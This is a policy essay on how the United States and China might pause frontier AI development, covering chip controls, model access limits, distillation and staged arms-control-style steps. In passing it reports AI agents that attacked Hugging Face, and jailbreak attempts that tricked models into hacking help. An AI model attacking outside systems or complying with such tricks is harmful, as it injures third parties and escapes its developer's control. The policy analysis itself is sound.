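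So far, a gradual exchange looks the least bad of these orders, because pressure alone has led to retaliation and relief alone has achieved very little. But the exchange depends on Washington loosening controls on schedule, which Congress may not allow. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, and GZERO Media expects the Democrats, who won both houses in November, to take a firmer line.

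### States that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. A developer in a third country could carry on training, and a Chinese or American company could move there. Scher and colleagues therefore want a wider coalition, which raises the question of what to do about states that won't join.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members stopped buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, and every country eventually joined. The treaty exempted outside countries that could show they were keeping to its limits.

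AI chips suit this method better than most goods because so few companies can make them. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop China from getting around American controls, but it already contains much of what export controls would need to support a pause. Its main provision, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), requires a supplier anywhere in the world to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

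The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. At the speed used earlier, 750 chips would take about 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶. A similar rule could therefore keep outsiders from training at the frontier, but it would not stop them from breaking a low limit, and it would not affect chips they already had.

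Under the rule, most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Malaysia seems to have responded. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But the licence requirement exempts chips going to American companies that meet reporting rules. A pause coalition that made such an exception for its own firms would look like a cartel, especially to the states it most wanted to recruit.

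Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November rule. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had urged the Trump administration to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage. In a pause, a country's tier could depend on whether it accepted the limits and inspections rather than on how friendly it was with Washington.

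Export conditions would be hardest to enforce against large countries outside the agreement. The countries that export nuclear technology had agreed to require full international inspections from their customers. In 2008 they exempted India, largely because the United States wanted a closer relationship with it, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that expects a similar exemption from chip controls has little reason to join a pause.

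Controls on chip exports to countries outside the agreement should start together with the pause. If the United States imposed them before reaching an agreement with China, those countries could eventually turn to Chinese suppliers, and China would have every reason to sell to them. Once the United States and China were both in the agreement, each would have to apply the same rule to its own exports, including Huawei's, and outsiders would have almost nowhere else to buy chips. An exception like the Montreal Protocol's would also help, because a country such as India or France might refuse to join a treaty written by Washington and Beijing but still be willing to let inspectors confirm that it was not training anything above the limit.

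## Limiting access to models before stopping development

A company that has just finished a dangerous model can restrict access to it within days, without interrupting work on the next one. Chip controls take months or years to have much effect, and a reciprocal pause requires another party to agree. Restricting access can prepare for a pause by making rivals learn more slowly, but it can also become a reason not to pause.

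### Ways of restricting a finished model

A developer can release a new model to a few users first and to others later (a staged release), or keep it in-house for some months. The developer can also vet users so that, for example, a security firm gets a tool for finding software flaws but an anonymous account does not. Or it can give everyone the model but withhold some functions, usually by training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

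Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply with them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts over time and applies stricter refusals to those it considers risky.

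Access limits depend on protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and try to train the refusals away. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. Once a model's weights are public, access to it can't be limited. IFP wants US agencies to agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

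Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026) points out that this is often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. But in testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described three Chinese firms that had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, in breach of its terms. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

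Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse. It says its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent so far, but they may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 per cent. Chinese developers can get around these measures through resellers, who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and some of whom sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning helps least in coding, because the model's edits and test runs usually happen on the customer's own machine, where the customer can record them.

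Governments can impose limits too. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* notes that Trump took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline in 2026, and quotes a description of American policy as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". Chinese regulation had a similar effect in 2023, when companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals.

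### How much China gains from following

Restricting access to American models would do little to slow Chinese laboratories unless those models have helped them progress faster. The December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind today and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models on a common index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. This is what scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls a backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Gan's catch-up time, by contrast, is forward-looking. Epoch also dates models by public release. American companies often keep their best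 models internal for months, while Chinese ones tend to release quickly, so ChinaTalk's author would personally add about two months to the American lead, an adjustment the headline figure does not include.

The second figure rests on an IFP calculation about chips:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how abilities have grown with computing power, that should give a lead of about 13 months.
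2. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months.
3. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months. This is two doublings, or the equivalent of four times as many chips.
4. The remaining lead is 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observed.

ChinaTalk thinks that following saves a laboratory slightly more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of a follower's advantages. A trailing laboratory can buy older training data at a fraction of the original price and copy methods that others have already proven. It may also steal secrets or hear about them.

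The estimate of 6.5 months agrees with Epoch's figure, which is reassuring, but it rests on little evidence. Some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation can work very well, but not how much of a Chinese flagship model came from Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported was very mixed. Beren (2026), who works at an AI company that uses distillation, argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. China also has plenty of experts who could write such data, though more slowly and at greater cost.

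Events in November are consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate but don't confirm it. Z.ai was late with its flagship GLM-5.5, and an unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the new limits on rented chips arrived in the same weeks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation would be felt sooner, in updates to existing models, while limits on computing power would do more to delay the large training runs behind new flagships. Moonshot, another accused company, denies that its recent gains came from distillation.

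Chinese developers may also respond by depending less on American work. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance's founder banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could close the gap but would hardly let China get ahead. If access limits lead more Chinese companies to do the same, the limits would slow China now but leave it better able to overtake a paused leader later.

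### Slower inputs or later releases

ChinaTalk applies its estimates to two scenarios. In the first, the United States restricts inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the second, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety tests.

Restricting inputs shrinks the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that this would eliminate it. Under the doubling rule, if American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their computing advantage would fall from 16 times to 8, shortening their lead by about 3.25 months, to about three. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would eventually disappear. These estimates assume that following stays worth 6.5 months, and they leave out limits on automated research, which could slow American laboratories much more than losing some chips.

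A later release differs because it also leaves the follower without a model to follow in the meantime. In ChinaTalk's example, following saves China six months, and American laboratories hold their models for six months longer. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, a Chinese laboratory matches it in August, seven months later. Without anything to follow, the Chinese laboratory would need 13 months. How much waiting until July would delay the Chinese laboratory depends on how much of China's gain comes from the released model itself.

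| American release | Share of China's gain that needs the release | China matches the model in | Lead in released models | Lead including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | August | 7 months | 7 months |
| July | All | February | 7 months | 13 months |
| July | Half | November | 4 months | 10 months |
| July | None | August | 1 month | 7 months |

The second row is ChinaTalk's example. China loses six months of new models to learn from, so the publicly visible lead stays the same while the real lead grows. The third row is probably closer to the truth, because secrets can be stolen and gossip can spread before a model is released. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Epoch AI mentions that several laboratories followed soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and that a small academic team nearly reproduced the protein-folding system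 AlphaFold 2 within seven months despite limited public information.

Delay also has diminishing returns. If the company waited a full year, the Chinese laboratory would still match the model on its own in February, one month after the American release. Once waiting no longer slows the follower, each further month of delay shortens the public lead by a month.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. A country that can safely slow down alone does not need to make its pause conditional on another country's. The conclusion seems reasonable for modest limits on inputs and for delays of a few months, but it does not extend to a full stop, because China would keep closing the gap until it caught up.

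### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI combined a halt in development with access limits in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

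On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. The only evidence outsiders had of the pause came from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first press report, relied on the company's account. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but those tests would not show whether the paused work had stopped.

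On 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended, OpenAI disclosed it publicly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads were still waiting for safer environments, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. These details make the account more believable, but a rival could not have confirmed any of them from outside the data centres.

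OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September. A competitor that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have learned of the restart from OpenAI, four days late.

The same announcement confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, but Astra had also found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who could independently confirm that the flaws were real. A small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions first, and other defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. At the release two days later, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

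Ordinary outsiders could not test anything until the release. Anyone with an account can ask the public version for help breaking into a browser and see whether it refuses, but they cannot see who the testers are or what OpenAI's staff do with the unrestricted model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model, which had a key role in the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders cannot confirm that either.

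In this case, OpenAI halted training first and announced the access limits last, after it had resumed its largest training run. The limits replaced a longer halt by letting the company sell a model it considered critically dangerous while it kept working on the next one. OpenAI set all the conditions itself, and none depended on what a competitor did.

### Why a rival may see hoarding

OpenAI restricted access to Astra, but it still has a model that can break into well-protected systems, and people it has chosen can use that model. Even if OpenAI's motive is entirely safety, Chinese officials can't observe that motive. They could reasonably see an American company keeping a weapon for itself and its friends while Chinese defenders can't use the same tool to find vulnerabilities in their own software.

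American companies have also given Beijing reasons to doubt that they hide reasoning and block accounts only for safety. Anthropic has argued that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an article complaining that American politicians have turned a neutral technical practice into a matter of theft and national security. The complaint leaves out that the Chinese companies broke terms they had accepted, but it is probably a fair guide to how Beijing would interpret further restrictions.

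Unreleased models would also complicate the terms of a pause. Suppose American companies had spent a year releasing every model six months late, and both governments then agreed to freeze their models at the current level. China would think it was agreeing to stay seven months behind, when the real gap might be ten months or more. If it found out later, it would have good reason to feel cheated, even though nobody had broken the agreement.

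A developer can also use a restricted model to build the next one. The more a model helps with AI research, the less its owner loses by keeping it from customers. IFP warns that automated research inside a leading company could widen the gap between its internal and public models, and give the company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. IFP's pacing proposal would move computing power from the riskiest internal research to safety work and serving users. Delaying a release could do the opposite, because chips that would have run the new model for customers become available for research. The delay also deprives outsiders of one of the main signs of how fast the company is moving. Anthropic's six-week halt to releases has the same problem, since rivals can see that no new model has come out but not how quickly Anthropic is training one.

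People who want to widen the lead before slowing down may also have no way to tell when it is wide enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China comes more from vague impressions of its talent, data and electricity than from measured gaps, and that a longer lead would not dispel those impressions. If she is right, access limits meant to prepare for a pause could continue for years without the pause ever starting.

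### What access limits can do before a pause

Supporters of access limits can answer that nothing else works as quickly. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first public warning about Astra to a plan for who could use which functions, without having to ask a competitor or a foreign government. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, the company can immediately let in more users. A pause that needs both governments will take far longer to negotiate, and people could misuse the model in the meantime.

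A developer can lift a restriction at any time, but it cannot recall published weights or answers that somebody has already copied. This is a good reason to restrict a model before its wide release, without waiting until a pause is ready.

The charge of hoarding is harder to answer, but developers could weaken it. They could publish how long they have held each model back, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could confirm it. Developers could also report the flaws their models find in Chinese software to its maintainers, as OpenAI did with the two that Astra found. Neither measure would slow research inside the companies, so anyone worried mainly about that research would still want limits on training.

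AI developers also lose customers when access to their models is limited. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the US government's unpredictable decisions about who could use advanced models encouraged businesses to switch to Chinese models with published weights. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of American models grew by two-thirds in June, while use of Chinese models tripled. Much of this is because the Chinese models are far cheaper.

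An access limit protects the public only until someone else releases a similar model without one. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British assessment had put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber abilities. According to one forecast, a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House, by February 2027. If a Chinese company then publishes the weights, restrictions on Mythos will no longer keep those abilities from criminals. The Chinese government could prevent this by licensing such models or keeping them closed, and its regulators already have most of the means to do so. A company's access limit can work without China's cooperation at first, but after about six months it is unlikely to achieve much unless China restricts its own models too.

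## Carrying out restrictions step by step

Chip controls, inspections and a halt to training cannot all begin at the same time. Inspections cannot start until inspectors arrive, and whichever government acts first is vulnerable until the other follows. If the United States stopped training in January and China was due to stop in June, China could change its mind during those five months.

The usual remedy is to divide the deal into small steps, as the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to each country if both keep their promises, but a country that breaks its promise after the other has kept its own gets 20. If the whole deal is carried out at once, a country gets 10 more points by cheating than by cooperating. If the deal is split into ten steps worth 1 point each, a country that cheats on the first step gets 2 points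 and ends the deal, when it could have had 10 by completing every step.

On the tenth and last step, keeping the promise is worth 1 point and breaking it is worth 2. Both sides can foresee this, so neither expects that step to happen. The ninth step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out that step and every one before it. Small steps therefore work only if completing them brings a lasting benefit. If a completed deal is worth another 2 points, which a cheater would lose, keeping the last promise is worth more than breaking it (3 points against 2), and the earlier steps can go ahead too.

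### Small gestures and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to begin disarming without a treaty, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate, without waiting for a promise. The other side must be able to verify each step. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is a little larger. If it takes advantage, the first country retaliates just enough to restore the balance, then tries again. The first country keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so it isn't left defenseless if the other side exploits a concession.

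President Kennedy announced a conditional pause in a speech in June 1963, saying that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the partial test ban. The announcement probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments eight months earlier.

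The political scientist Andrew Kydd later asked what such gestures can prove. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he describes a costly signal as a step that a trustworthy government would take but an untrustworthy one would not. The step doesn't have to be a large sacrifice, but it has to hurt a cheater more than an honest government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest government gains 5 points from a pause, while a cheater gains 8 by signing and then breaking it. Either government has to take a first step before its rival will sign.

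| First step | Cost to an honest government | Cost to a cheater | Who would take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on safety | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| Switching off a tenth of its AI chips for a year | 6 | 6 | Only the cheater |
| Opening all large data centres to inspectors | 2 | 10 | Only the honest government |

The joint statement is no evidence that a party will comply. The second step is worse than useless as evidence, because it burdens an honest party and a cheater equally, and the cheater has more to gain. Inspections are useful evidence because a cheater would have to move or abandon its secret project.

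Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Giving up the tanks would have been much harder for a government planning to invade West Germany than for one that only wanted to defend itself.

This creates a problem for Osgood's method, because a step small enough to be safe may be too small to show whether the other side can be trusted. A party that plans to cheat can keep ten minor promises and then break the eleventh if it gains enough by doing so.

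Laboratory experiments support both men up to a point. In a 1978 experiment by Svenn Lindskold and Collins, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a script they thought was another person. A script that announced cooperative intentions and acted on them got more cooperation than one that copied the student's last move. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had pairs play the game twice and varied how the money was divided between the rounds. Starting small worked best, with most but not all of the money in the second round.

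Maoliang Ye and colleagues, in *One Step at a Time* (2020), put Chinese students in groups of four. Everyone in a group gained if all four paid in, but anyone who paid lost the money if one of the others did not. At the end, about 17 per cent of the groups that had played for the full stake from the start were cooperating. The figure was 33 per cent for groups whose stake began lower and then jumped to the full amount, and 61 per cent for groups whose stake rose gradually.

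The players risked small sums for about an hour, and none of them could develop anything in secret. Ye's game was also an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. The results are decent evidence that gradual steps build confidence, but much weaker evidence that such steps would restrain a government that wants to win.

A first gesture also has to look like an invitation to reciprocate. Seth Center led the US State Department delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he warned that Beijing may see American worries about safety as an opportunity to promote its own models abroad while the United States struggles with the dilemma. A company that pauses because it fears its own model sends a poor signal, since it would have paused whatever China did. Washington could instead announce that one named data centre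 will do no training for three months, and invite Chinese inspectors to check. The offer would be weak evidence of American intentions, but the United States would lose little if China ignored it.

### The unverified cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By a common estimate, the two countries' cuts took about 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. By contrast, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed that July.

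The two presidents could move so fast because neither was giving up much that he still wanted. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so American nuclear artillery in West Germany had lost its purpose. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Both countries kept thousands of long-range weapons, so a broken promise would have been embarrassing but not very dangerous.

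Nobody inspected the cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished them. Russia disagreed, and the two sides could not settle the matter because they had no agreed starting count. The problem was the lack of verification, not the order of the steps. Bush and Gorbachev probably could not have acted within days if they had included it.

The US and China have already made one AI promise of this kind, the November 2024 accord to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who called the accord "a breaking of the seal". Neither country gives up much by keeping this promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap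 between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field. A halt to frontier training could not safely go unverified, because both governments badly want to continue training.

### A freeze first, dismantlement later

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under international inspection. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern nuclear reactors by a target date of 2003. North Korea would begin dismantling its old facilities only when the first new reactor was complete. It did not have to account fully for its past plutonium production until shortly before the key reactor parts arrived.

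The freeze held for eight years and stopped two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. But the project ran years late, and workers did not pour the concrete for the first new reactor until August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods and used their plutonium for weapons. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

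The order of steps explains some of this failure. North Korea kept the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel rods, so it could restart within months. Inspectors were less likely to find the enrichment work because they had to wait years for full access. Both sides also had a reason to delay, since each doubted the other would ever complete the expensive last steps.

Other causes were at least as important. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and money for the oil often came late. The next administration was sceptical from the start. North Korea would probably have hidden its centrifuges under any timetable. Requiring dismantlement first might have prevented the outcome, but North Korea had little reason to agree, because the Yongbyon plant was all it had to bargain with.

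A pause that only stops training resembles this freeze, because the harder tasks of counting chips, moving them and restricting research wait for later.

### Limits before relief in Iran

The 2015 Iran deal required Iran to restrict its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the day international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. By then, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb had grown from two or three months to about a year.

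The deal also had a snapback, a procedure for automatically restoring the sanctions. A member could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old UN sanctions returned. A veto could only block that vote, so Russia and China could not use one to protect Iran.

This sequence worked. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, until President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. The deal lasted barely two years, which Astral Codex Ten cites as evidence that agreements decay. That is only partly right, because the deal ended when an election brought in a president who had campaigned against it.

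The order did affect who suffered from the withdrawal. By then Iran had already given up its uranium, while the United States could withdraw relief with a signature. The snapback protected countries that had lifted sanctions, but Iran had no equivalent remedy except to break the limits itself. After waiting a year, it announced a new breach about every 60 days and offered to reverse each one in exchange for relief, but it received none. Iran was using Osgood's method in reverse, taking small, public and reversible steps away from an agreement.

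The snapback also depended on who used it. When the United States tried in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. By then Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back. According to Perry World House, neither bombing nor pressure had made Iran give up its programme in negotiations as of November 2026.

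China would be in something like Iran's position if it admitted inspectors early in return for chip licences that a president could cancel. The safest arrangement is for the two sides' steps in each exchange to be about equally hard to undo.

### The six stages of Scher and colleagues

In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might get from today's talks to a ban on dangerous AI development. They call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it or give dates. The table summarises their stages, and its last column is a judgment about which party has more to lose at each stage.

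| Stage | What begins | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | A joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; early tracking of chips; research on verification | Whichever country keeps the cyber promise if the other does not |
| 2. Communication | Secure channels; yearly confidential disclosure of data centres and important AI systems; advance notice of large training runs | Probably China, since outsiders already know more about American data centres |
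| 3. Commitments | Negotiations on the ban; tests of ways to check how chips are used | Both, through what inspectors learn |
| 4. Deployment | Training limits, chip controls, regular inspections and research restrictions | The United States, which gives up its lead |
| 5. Preparation | Work on making superintelligence safe | Both, if a hidden project survives |
| 6. Superintelligence | Development under joint safeguards | Whichever is less ready to resume |

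The agreement would not restrict training until Stage 4, when almost all of its restrictions would take effect at once. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit, so neither country could train even a model like that again. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

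The early stages therefore build familiarity but do not test whether either government will accept a real sacrifice. In the terms of Ye's experiment, the stake stays low for three stages and then jumps. By Kydd's reasoning, a cheater could easily get through Stages 1 and 2, although the inspections tested in Stage 3 would reveal more.

Stage 4 would be safer if the governments split it into smaller steps. They could first ban only training runs larger than today's largest, which would take a long time on a small hidden stock of chips, and then lower the limit tenfold every six months as inspections improved.

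The two sides could also move their chips in instalments, though they would have to decide what counts as an equal instalment. If the United States had 20 million AI chips and China 2 million, moving 200,000 each would take 1 per cent of the American stock but 10 per cent of the Chinese. If each side instead moved 5 per cent of its stock at a time, the ratio would stay at ten to one throughout. Most chips may not need to move. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities where they stand, while clusters below 1,000 would have to be combined.

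Read literally, the draft lets a country suspected of a violation block an inspection of its own site, a weakness that matters most in the first months of Stage 4. Either party may request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. If the host refused, the other government would still have its own intelligence services, but there would be no agreed next step for resolving its suspicion.

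The stages also include no relief from chip export controls, so China would disclose its data centres in Stage 2 while American restrictions stayed in force. China might reasonably call that a one-sided start. The staged exchange of chip relief for access, outlined earlier, would fit here.

Some Americans think the United States would be exposed at every stage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They conclude that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. McGuire, who is equally hawkish, says China is sceptical of arms control because it thinks such agreements weakened the Soviet Union. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. The record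 of the Geneva talks fits McGuire's and Sullivan's accounts better. Still, Dodge and Hochberg are right that the same legal promise may bind one country more than the other, which is a reason to match the two countries' steps in terms of chips and access that inspectors can count.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against letting them drift into enforceable limits, and it points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also started with talks. Staged plans are meant to lead from talks to enforceable limits, so somebody who opposes Stage 4 has a reason to be wary of Stage 1. But the drift has been very slow, and the 2024 talks in Geneva had no successor for more than two years.

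By late 2026 the two governments had parts of the first two stages in place: the nuclear accord, a reported understanding on military decisions and plans for an incident channel. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) fears people may remember the September summit as a fatal blunder. Neither government has declared its chips to the other or promised advance notice of training runs, the first steps that would require them to give up anything of value.

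Asia Society expects the current process to take at least one to two years and not to end in a single arms-control treaty. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes an agreement harder, because chips spread and training gets more efficient. A limit that the governments negotiate in Stage 3 may be too high by the time it takes effect in Stage 4.

### Plan A's timetable

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the two countries make their deal in 2029. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development that might otherwise take one year should be spread over perhaps a decade.

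| Date | What begins | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Joint control over the supply of new chips | The United States gives up sole control of its chip exports, and China admits auditors to its factories |
| From 2029 | A search for all existing chips, then their transfer to sites that both sides audit | The side whose chips go first |
| About 2030 to 2035 | Training under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate | The United States, as its methods become public |
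| 2035 to 2040 | A pause at about the level of the best human experts | Both, if hidden chips are still running |
| 2040 | Development towards superintelligence resumes | The side less ready to restart |

Chip controls and inspections begin about six years before the pause. Neither country would have to stop development entirely while relying on untested equipment, and the ceiling would limit training in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, so it could be ready early in the period when the ceiling rises. This sequence is more gradual than the one from Scher's group, which introduces every restriction in Stage 4.

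The AI Futures Project expects the search to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that a cheater would use the other 1.5 per cent for a secret military project, which it calculates would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Counted from 2029, that period would end only shortly after the restart in 2040. If the search missed 3 per cent of chips, or the secret project found better algorithms, the pause would have to end earlier or start with a lower ceiling.

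The deal would also have to last through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, whereas the Iran deal didn't survive its first change of president. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that in the scenario only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A candidate could easily blame the agreement with China for some of the job losses, or promise to win the race instead. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that going too slowly risks the collapse of the deal, and points out that even START and its successor eventually lapsed. The successor, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

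The steps might be easier to keep if each brought a benefit that a new president would be reluctant to lose. Plan A offers some benefits like this, since both countries would keep getting better models until 2035 and could use them throughout the pause. But the promise of restarting development in 2040 is less valuable to a politician who has to win an election in 2036.

### A deal made in an emergency

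Others doubt that governments will go through stages at all. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risk, have interviewed leading arms control negotiators about a treaty with China. They concluded that there won't be one on the present course. In an interview with Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because ratification would need two-thirds of the votes in the Senate. He expects that an AI incident will kill people, perhaps by cutting off power to 93 million Americans for a month, and that Trump will then negotiate directly with Xi. The brothers want the United States to start preparing now to enforce such a deal, because it does not yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

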